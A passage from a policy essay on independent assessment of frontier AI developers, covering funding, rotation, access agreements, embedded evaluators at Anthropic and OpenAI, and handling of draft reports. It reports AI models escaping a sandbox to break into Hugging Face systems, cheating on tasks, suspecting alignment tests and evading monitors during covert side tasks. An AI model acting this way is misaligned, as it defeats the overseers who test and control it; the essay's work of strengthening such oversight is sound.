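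Others prefer a pooled fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The companies could begin without waiting for a law. But the Forum is their own association, and a company that dislikes the results could stop contributing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into an irrevocable trust, and trustees must approve ending a member's contract. This protects individual members well, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

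Kalkar and colleagues would make the contributions compulsory. One body would decide which assessors are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from companies in advance, then choose and pay the assessor for each job. Fees would rise with the complexity of the work. Neither companies nor assessors would have any say in governing the fund. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessors could veto its use. The reserve may be the most valuable part of the plan, because it would pay for back-checks like those that accompanied outside assignment in the Gujarat trial.

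Kalkar and colleagues cite two precedents for their plan which show that an industry can pay for its own scrutiny through compulsory fees, but neither has a fund that assigns private assessors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies, collects compulsory fees from those companies. The fees pay for the supervision, and the companies still hire their auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials, but the agency does those reviews itself. Gujarat is better evidence for a fund that assigns assessors, though its auditors had a much easier job. Some of the plan's authors also work for organisations in the evaluation business, which might receive money from such a fund.

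A public body could do the assessments itself and charge developers for them, as the drug regulator does. It would have no client to please, and a law could give it powers that no private assessor has to enter premises, question staff and copy documents. Scale argues that building government testing facilities would be slow and expensive and would probably not meet demand. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells private assessments, but the difficulty is real. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts as problems for a public body that only designates assessors. These problems would be greater for a body that also had to hire scarce engineers. A government eager for its country to win the AI race might also put pressure on its own assessors.

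Philanthropy has paid for much of the most critical work so far, and it can support research that no developer or ministry would commission. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding "unpredictable and insufficient" for a system that covers every major developer. Donors also can't compel a developer to give assessors access. They might do more good by paying for repeat checks of assessments that developers have commissioned. These checks sometimes require only public information and released models.

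| Option | Main advantage | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selects and pays | Quick, and possible today | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Regulator assigns, developer pays | The developer can't shop for leniency | The assessor may want to please the regulator |
| Compulsory pooled fund assigns | Can also pay for repeat checks | The fund relies on its administrator's judgement |
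| Public body assesses | Can have legal powers of access | Ministers control its budget |
| Philanthropy pays | No fee from the developer | The developer still controls access |

Having a regulator assign the assessor, while the developer pays a fixed fee, looks like the best first step where a law already requires an audit. Illinois could do this by changing who retains the assessor, without first creating a fund. A pool becomes worth its administrative cost when there are enough assessments to spread the work and a regular need for repeat checks. Until legislators act, a developer acting alone can at most give up some of its power in advance. It could promise an assessor several years of access and tokens, set any fee at the start, and agree to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. Even then, the developer could still choose a lenient assessor.

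### Rotation, cooling-off and the shortage of assessors

Every option above depends on qualified assessors being available. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. They quote other researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which often share friends, training and ideas about which risks matter. Changing who pays assessors would not enlarge this pool or make it less entangled with the companies.

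Replacing assessors after a fixed period, known as rotation, addresses the ties they form with developers during the work. The studies of credit ratings and factory audits suggest that these ties make assessors more lenient. But rotation can't help much while the developer picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent false reports, presumably because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

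If an outside body chooses the assessors, rotation need not require more of them, since four assessors can swap among four developers. But an assessor that has spent a year learning a developer's monitoring system would leave just as that knowledge became useful. It would make sense to rotate the person who leads the work more often than the organisation, and to stagger the changes so that someone on each team remembers the previous assessment.

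Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a developer and an assessor, do more harm when few people are qualified to be assessors. The harm also depends on how widely the rule applies. Suppose that 60 people are qualified to assess frontier models, and that 12 of them arrive from developers each year to replace 12 who leave. If newcomers had to wait two years before doing any assessment, 24 people, or 40% of the pool, would be idle at any time. If they came in equal numbers from four developers and had to wait only before assessing their former employer, six people, or 10% of the pool, would be barred from assessing each developer. These figures are invented, but the narrower rule will always exclude fewer people, and it still prevents people from judging their own recent work.

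A strict rule on shares also makes the shortage worse, because people who have worked at a developer often own part of it. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a former employee may have to stay off that company's assessments long after the cooling-off period ends. The exclusion is still worth having, because someone who could gain a large sum if a model launches on time should not help decide whether it is safe, however scarce their skills are. They could still assess other developers, unless their shares would give them a financial interest in delaying a competitor's model.

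Moves from assessor to developer need more care than they usually get. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's secrets when outsiders work in its offices. To protect its secrets, the developer mainly wants to stop evaluators from joining its competitors, but the public has more reason to worry about evaluators who hope to join the developer itself. A contract that the developer drafts could easily ban only moves to competitors, and a reader might mistake that "cooling-off period" for a safeguard of independence. If developers offer far more pay than assessors can, a one-year ban on joining a developer will deter some good people from assessment altogether, unless the assessor or a pooled fund pays them for the wait.

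The longer-term answer is to have more assessors. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and for new entrants. They would also approve assessors for particular kinds of work, so that a firm could qualify to test defences against cyberattacks without knowing about biological weapons. Where no single organisation has all the skills, several could work together under one that takes responsibility for the result, which Brundage and colleagues also support. To check that newcomers are competent, Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases with known answers into an assessor's routine work, as forensic laboratories do, so that the assessor has to treat every case with the same care. These tests would work best for narrow tasks, such as spotting harmful actions in a model's logs, because nobody knows the right answer for a new model's overall risk.

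## Agreeing on access and questions before and during the assessment

Even an independent assessor can learn very little if the developer decides from day to day what the assessor may see. FedRAMP's reviewers, for example, spent more than three years asking Microsoft for the same diagrams. In a September 2026 paper for the research institute GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and embedded assessors agree on their terms in advance. Companies that hire testers to break into their networks already agree beforehand on written rules for what the testers may attack and how.

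### What to settle before the work starts

The agreement should cover:

- the scope, meaning the claims that the assessor will test and the version of the system it will examine;
- which models the assessor may use, including unreleased ones, and how much computing power comes with them;
- which staff it may question and which internal records it may read;
- how it can ask for more once the work has begun, and how soon the developer must answer;
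- security rules for devices, notes and copies;
- legal protection for testing in good faith;
- how long the work lasts, and what would extend it.

The scope of an assessment usually starts from a claim the developer has made. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. OpenAI also hopes they will protect against blind spots. But a developer makes no claims about risks it hasn't noticed, so the agreement should leave the assessor some time for its own questions.

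The scope should also include the date of the system version being assessed. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Without the date, a reader might think the findings describe the expanded system.

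Access to a model can mean more than sending it questions and reading the answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps. In 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Apollo would not have seen these signs from the answers alone.

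Assessors may also need checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late to catch some problems. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, whose stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during training. An assessor with only the final version would see the result of that rise but struggle to trace the cause.

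The amount of computing power can also change the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the allowance in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing a score like this as performance with that allowance, not as the limit of what the model can do. If a developer gives an assessor too small an allowance, the assessor can cite this advice to argue for more.

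The playbook mostly covers how to design and report tests, and OpenAI says it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI added four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Assessors should treat such lists as open to negotiation, since a developer that writes the list can leave out its weakest area. If assessors need the developer's original prompts and scoring rules, they should ask for them before signing an agreement, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these are often hard to get.

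Strict security rules can make broader access possible, because a developer can show more if it knows that nothing will leave the building. In the summer review at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work similarly, in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. But Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an assessor's notes could undermine the assessor's independence. If the developer can read the notes, it also learns which employees have been critical.

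The length of an assessment affects how far the assessor can follow up unexpected findings. A fixed period is easy to plan, but it may end before the assessor has investigated its most important finding. The assessment can instead continue until the assessor has completed an agreed set of tests, although the parties may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers keep changing their models and the tools those models can use. They cite US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident government inspectors.

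If that isn't possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. A developer that decides each time whether to invite assessors may invite them mainly when it expects a good report. Unannounced visits would let assessors see the company on an ordinary day, but developers need time to vet visitors and set up their access. An embedded assessor has already been vetted and given access, so it could make spot checks with little extra preparation.

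### Access parity and reasons for refusal

No list can include everything an assessor will need, because some of the most important requests follow from unexpected findings. Charnock and colleagues address this with access parity, under which the assessor sees what the developer's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. Suppose an assessor wants the records of every occasion last month when an agent tried to use a tool without permission. If the agreement contains only a fixed list, the developer can refuse because these records aren't on it. Under parity, the assessor is entitled to the records if the developer's own risk team can open them.

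Giving the assessor the same access as the internal risk team also protects the developer, because the assessor isn't entitled to product plans or salary records that the team can't see. The agreement should specify which internal team is the benchmark, since access can vary widely within one company.

Charnock and colleagues want a developer that turns down a request to give the assessor a specific reason. The assessor can then look for a way around the problem. If the records contain customers' names, the developer can remove them. If lawyers want to protect a privileged document, an engineer may be able to explain the same facts. An assessor who gets no reason has to guess whether the developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

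Giving an assessor the same access as a developer's own risk team is not always enough. If the developer keeps that team away from a secret project, the assessor won't hear about the project either. Employees also know many things that access permissions don't cover, such as which safety dashboard their colleagues ignore. An assessor should therefore be able to ask for more access than the internal team has when that team can't see enough to judge the risk.

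### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Some of the most useful tests look like attacks. An assessor may try to get an agent out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) or get a harmful action past the developer's monitors. Doing this without permission could break a contract or even the law. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise in the contract that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It should cover reporting as well as testing, because an assessor that fears a lawsuit may test less or report its findings more mildly.

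The agreement should list the methods that the safe harbour permits and state what would end its protection. Vague terms might not reassure an honest assessor, and the protection could extend to someone who explored unrelated systems out of curiosity if the terms are very broad.

A developer's promise also doesn't bind anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If something similar happened during an assessor's test, the victim could still sue the assessor. For tests that carry this risk, the assessor should ask the developer to cover any claims by outsiders.

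Courts can also demand documents that both sides meant to keep private. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues propose that the assessor tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also say that agreements should preserve whistleblowing rights, so that a promise of secrecy doesn't stop an assessor from reporting serious wrongdoing to the authorities.

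### METR's questions to Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records a dialogue between an assessor and a developer in unusual detail. Anthropic's report considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, which the two sides discussed in comments on the document and in a shared Slack channel. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some over several rounds, and sent Anthropic a draft of its review two weeks later.

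Some of the replies changed METR's assessment. METR initially had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from its automated scans of the tasks. It also told METR that the scans had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the concern to a minor one.

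METR dropped two other minor issues. It had wanted evidence on whether the model mentioned cheating in its written reasoning when it cheated on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that it generally did. METR had also wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had, and was satisfied with what Anthropic told it about the cause. Separately, METR removed other issues because Anthropic had revised the risk report, where readers can look for the new text.

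Other answers made Anthropic look worse. The company told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer this if it had only wanted to persuade METR. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

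Readers can judge some of these changes better than others. METR published the main points of the reply about training tasks, so a reader who thinks 4% is too large a gap can disagree with the downgrade. METR revealed less about the refusals, saying only that Anthropic had given it information about the cause. Readers can't tell whether the cause was a harmless change in training or whether METR accepted an explanation that another expert would have doubted, so they have to trust METR. Other assessors also can't check whether the same explanation holds for the next model.

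This case matters little because the issue was minor and METR marked it as resolved by private correspondence. METR also kept its main criticisms, which were that Anthropic's alignment tests were weaker evidence if the model could tell they were tests, and that Anthropic had shown too little about the limits of the model's abilities. If Anthropic had simply worn METR down, these criticisms would probably have softened too.

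If an assessor drops a serious issue for reasons it doesn't publish, readers need to know what kind of evidence it relied on. Even when the details must stay secret, the assessor could disclose whether it received data or just a statement, and whether it checked what it received. For instance, METR reports that Anthropic "wrote to us" about how the model reasoned when it cheated, but doesn't mention having seen the transcripts.

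### Short stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's own agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The staff member found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought at least one of them would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that embedded assessors can find things that outside testers would miss. But one person looking at part of the monitoring can't show how many more vulnerabilities there are.

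Assessors had less time on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. They initially had only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI later agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so the team could resolve questions and address limitations in earlier versions of its report. The assessors asked how OpenAI had compiled the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

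The extra days didn't remove the main restrictions. The team could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. From the material it had, the team concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Without access to the model, it couldn't run an obvious check of this conclusion, which was to explain the scoring to the model, run the test again, and see whether it still tried to break in.

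The team also had far more material than three people could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". With more time, the investigators could have checked more of the agents' work.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, appears to have been a separate exercise. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and CNA reported that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI gave the two organisations quite different access that summer, perhaps because it had to arrange the investigation of the break-in at short notice. A developer that agreed on terms for such investigations in advance would not have to negotiate them during a crisis.

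### The promises of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

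Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Tom's Guide noted that standards for access and reporting were still unsettled. METR's team of six followed in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR is so far the only assessor in the highest of the company's three tiers. For METR at least, these terms are close to what Amodei promised.

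OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four assessors on much narrower terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
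| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within this run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, documents and staff |

According to ITPro, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. But none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, as Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate to approach the team.

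Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or creates security risks, or to protect intellectual property. These grounds are legitimate, but intellectual property could cover almost anything inside an AI company. Under the rule Charnock and colleagues propose, OpenAI would have to explain what harm it expected from each disclosure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least make the restrictions known.

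OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

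The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of employee-level access, and the published terms support his conclusion. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, who saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for slightly better access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" In his promise, Altman had not specified which systems and staff the assessors would have access to, or for how long, so they still had to negotiate each of these terms.

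### Objections to embedded assessors

AI companies worry that assessors embedded in their offices could take secrets to a rival. These assessors may also overhear things unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can log what assessors do, seat them away from unrelated projects and make them wait before they join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move to a rival immediately. Remote testing is also risky, because a thief could steal the assessor's login details. These are good answers, but seating assessors too far from everyone else will also prevent some of the chance discoveries that make their presence worthwhile.

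Embedded assessments take time and money because the developer's staff have to vet the assessors, set up their access and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a staff coordinator, and they expect the benefits of these assessments to substantially outweigh the time and money spent. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one such incident could justify a lot of supervision. Assessors should also be able to talk to staff other than the coordinator.

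The burden may be heavier for the assessors, who have few qualified people to send. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they can examine a few important questions well, as the three-week stay at Anthropic suggests. Their reports should state which parts of the company nobody examined.

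Employees may say less when an assessor is in the room, or move sensitive discussions to a channel the assessor can't see. Charnock and colleagues recommend comparing interviews with internal records and with direct tests of the systems. These comparisons can expose a false answer, but they are less likely to reveal a worry that nobody wrote down.

Staff may also change their answers under pressure from the company. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Five at first answered that it was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them but couldn't tell how much. An assessor would reduce this problem by asking such questions itself and keeping respondents' names confidential.

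According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors. Agreements should therefore protect employees who answer an assessor's questions in good faith, and tell them clearly what they may share.

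Assessors who spend months with a developer's staff may grow too close to them. As a safeguard, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the assessor's organisation who aren't based at the developer should review the findings from time to time. But if the evidence can't leave the developer's premises, these reviewers will see little more than the assessors' conclusions. The agreement should let them spend a few days on site reading the evidence.

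## Correcting errors and recording disagreement in the draft

Assessors usually show the system's owner a draft of their report before publishing it. US federal programmes have long had written procedures for this step. These procedures differ mainly in whether the owner's reply can change what the assessor wrote.

### How federal assessors handle replies

Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a system owner can respond to the assessor's report in an addendum, which can't change the findings. The owner may use it to explain the background, rebut particular findings, correct the record or describe repairs already made. The authorizing official considers both documents and can question either side.

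The framework treats repairs the same way. If an assessor finds that a server accepts weak passwords and the agency fixes it the next day, the assessor tests the server again and adds the new result to the report without removing the old one. Even a finding that the owner considers trivial stays in. The official can therefore see that the weakness is gone but was there when the assessor arrived, which is a clue to how well the agency looks after its other systems.

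The addendum works because one official has a duty to read it. However, an assessor's plain mistake may stay in the main report, with the correction in a separate document that later readers might not open.

Owners may also get a chance to object before a draft exists. *RMH Chapter 4 Security Assessment Authorization* describes how this works at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes. The assessor discusses the findings with the people responsible for the system at a closing meeting, then drafts the report. This meeting can quickly clear up misunderstandings, but if the owner talks the assessor out of a finding there, an addendum rule offers no protection, because the finding never reaches the report. Assessors should write down their findings before such a meeting and keep the list.

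Government auditors follow a different procedure, which GAO sets out in the Yellow Book. Officials of the audited agency comment on the draft. The auditors amend the report if they find an objection valid, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. For example, GAO kept its 2019 recommendations on cloud security despite the Environmental Protection Agency's objections. This procedure is more demanding for auditors than the addendum, because they have to decide who is right, but it gives readers one corrected document that includes the disputes.

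Under the Defense Department's CMMC programme, an assessor can re-evaluate a requirement that a company has failed during the assessment and for 10 business days after its active phase, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The company must have additional evidence that it meets the requirement. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) adds that this evidence must not change or limit the effectiveness of requirements the company has already met. A company could not, for instance, pass a remote-access requirement by switching off logging it needs for another.

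It is less clear what counts as additional evidence. Summit 7's *Boeing Principal CMMC with Brett Cox*, the notes to a podcast, advises that the 10 days are for clarifying existing evidence, not building new evidence. The notes add that the Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, still has to make this official. The distinction would be worth copying in AI assessments. A company that finds last month's training records in another folder has shown that the assessor's finding was wrong, whereas one that trains its staff during the 10 days has fixed a problem the assessor correctly found.

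CMMC also allows appeals. The Cyber AB's *Appeals Process* covers disputes elevated to the Cyber AB over certification assessments by private firms. When government assessors do the work, the assessed organisation has 21 days to appeal in writing and must list the disputed requirements, according to the rule in the eCFR. A company that passed by mistake has no reason to appeal, so appeals have the same bias as owners' comments on drafts.

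Voluntary assessments of frontier models have no authorizing official or appeals body, so if the developer and the assessor can't settle a dispute, readers have to judge it themselves. To do that, they need to see both positions.

### Four kinds of comment

An assessor's response to a comment should depend on what the developer is claiming. Suppose an assessor sends a model 100 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the developer's filter blocks 70 of them. In the draft, the assessor calls this a serious weakness. The table shows four replies the developer might make.

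| Kind of comment | The developer's reply | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | The filter also blocked two requests that the assessor scored as failures | Check the two records, change the figure to 72 if the developer is right, and note the correction |
| Missing evidence | A second filter, which the assessor never tested, stops most of the other requests | Ask to test the second filter, and report what evidence arrived after the draft |
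| System changed since | The developer has retrained the filter, and it now blocks 90 | Keep the 70 with its date, and add the 90 as a retest or as the developer's claim |
| Difference of judgement | Blocking 70 is good for a filter of this type, so the weakness isn't serious | Keep the wording unless the argument is persuasive, and print the developer's view |

Factual errors are the easiest to deal with. The developer should point to the record that proves the mistake, and the assessor should check it before changing the draft. The assessor should replace a result outright only when a comment corrects a factual error.

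Evidence that was missing from the draft needs more care when the developer supplies it, because the developer chooses it knowing which finding it has to rebut. A developer that has tested its second filter ten times could send only the best result, so the assessor should ask for the results of every test of that filter. If the developer won't provide them, or won't let the assessor run its own test, the finding should stand, with the developer's statement beside it. If the evidence was missing because the assessor never asked for it, the assessor should admit that.

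The old result is still useful after the system has changed, because it shows what the developer was willing to run before an outsider examined it. The assessor should use new requests in the retest, since the developer may have trained the new filter on the 100 in the draft.

An assessor may change a judgement in response to a developer's comments, which would be pointless if it never did, but it should tell readers that it did and why. If their contract allows developers to correct only facts, they have a reason to present judgements as facts, so the assessor should classify each comment. A practical test is whether someone could settle the question by looking at a record, as they could for the number of blocked requests but not for the use of the word "serious".

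Developers tend to point out only the mistakes that hurt them, which can bias the report in their favour even when the assessor handles every comment properly. Suppose a draft contains ten factual errors, five that make the developer look worse than it is and five that make it look better. The developer points out four of the unfavourable errors and none of the favourable ones, and the assessor corrects those four. The final report is more accurate, with six errors instead of ten, but five of the six favour the developer.

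To counter this, the assessor could ask the developer to confirm in writing that it has reported every error it noticed, including those that made it look better. A developer that kept quiet about a flattering mistake would then be making a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing. The assessor could also have someone with no stake in the result check the draft against the evidence.

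A log of comments would make all this easier to check later. Each entry should include what the developer asked for, how the assessor classified the comment, and what changed. The developer should also have a deadline for commenting, and ten business days, as in CMMC, seems reasonable for most reports. If the developer hasn't replied by then, the assessor should be free to finish the report and note that it received no comments.

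### METR's review of an Anthropic survey

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's work on automated research is a good example, although here the assessor was correcting the developer's document. An appendix to the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes how METR worked. On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to its February risk report. METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

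Sending the list first was sensible because it let the two sides sort out the facts before there was a full text to argue about. Anthropic then had 13 days between the draft and the finished versions. But the process took more than seven weeks, and the review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Slow exchanges are a bigger problem when developers replace their models this quickly.

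The clearest disagreement was about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher, because most of the company's other tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic had followed up with five employees, four of whom then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published sentence inaccurate. It proposed reporting instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

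Anthropic may well have been right about what the fifth person meant, but it had reported its interpretation as an answer. METR rated this a significant issue, the middle of its three grades. It uses that grade for problems that create real uncertainty about a claim but don't overturn the report's main conclusion.

METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic, an exception to the expectation that owners won't volunteer mistakes in their own favour. This shows the value of correspondence, because someone with only the public report could not have found the error.

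METR kept its mention of the missing answer in its original review but, expecting a correction, left that and a minor issue out of the updated one. The minor issue was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but Anthropic's report omitted that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

With those issues gone, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. But the better mark it gave in May relied on changes that METR expected but Anthropic had not yet made. When METR updated its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, it worked from a revised text that it received on 3 March. If Anthropic had left the sentence unchanged, the May update would have assessed a version of the report that didn't exist.

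METR guarded against this by recommending the original review to readers and promising another update if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinions. A more cautious assessor would publish the original review immediately and withhold the second until the correction appeared, which would give the developer a reason to make the correction quickly.

METR kept its more important criticisms in both versions because rewording could not resolve them. The lowest probability that staff could choose in the survey was "<50%", so 15 people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as 15 who thought it was close to zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%. It also argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example if models carried out all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

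To record these differences of judgement about what the evidence proves, METR separately rated Anthropic's reasoning, its presentation of the evidence and METR's own agreement with each claim. METR could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low while finding the report's evidence for it inadequate. It was also uncertain about an intermediate step in the argument, that the risk was low if the model couldn't fully automate research. With a single verdict, METR would have had to endorse an argument it thought weak or reject a conclusion it believed.

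METR's agreement covered only the section it had reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that in August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The company had discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The filter failure was unrelated to the survey, and METR had stated that it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. But a reader who took METR's review as approval of the whole February report would have been misled.

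METR lists the differences between the two published versions, but not the changes it made between the list of 25 March and the reviews of 27 April. Anthropic may have corrected some misunderstandings in that time, or METR may have softened some criticisms. The harsh verdict on the evidence makes it unlikely that METR softened them much, but only a log of comments could rule that out.

### Softening between draft and final

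An owner that sees the draft can dispute individual sentences, and an assessor that hopes to return may concede some of them. A 2014 scandal at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) helps test this objection because reporters could compare drafts with final reports.

USAID's inspector general audits the agency's foreign aid programmes. Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014) recounts an October 2014 Washington Post report that senior people in the inspector general's office had softened criticism in its audits. Eight current auditors and employees, anonymous for fear of retribution, complained that negative findings had disappeared from audits between 2011 and 2013. In some cases the office had moved the findings into confidential letters to senior USAID officials.

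One audit concerned $4.6 million that USAID had secretly paid to the Egyptian government to free 16 American aid workers. A confidential 21-page version from May 2012 questioned whether the payment was legal. The office later cut it to nine pages and removed the critical findings. According to Common Dreams' *Whistleblowers Expose USAID's Pervasive Hidden Failures* (2014), the Post found that "more than 400 negative references" had disappeared between the draft and final versions of the audits it examined. In the opinion column *Obama's Phony Foreign Aid Reforms*, Bovard gives the number of drafts as 12, which would mean an average of more than 30 deletions per audit.

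The office replied that it took its independence and credibility "very seriously" and had confidence in its work, staff and managers. It promised to work with Congress and other inspectors general on any concerns, but did not explain why the findings were missing. The acting inspector general withdrew his nomination for the permanent post hours before the story appeared (Tyson, 2014, *USAID watchdog seeks to restore credibility following misconduct allegations*). The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said his committee was working with the office to find out what had happened.

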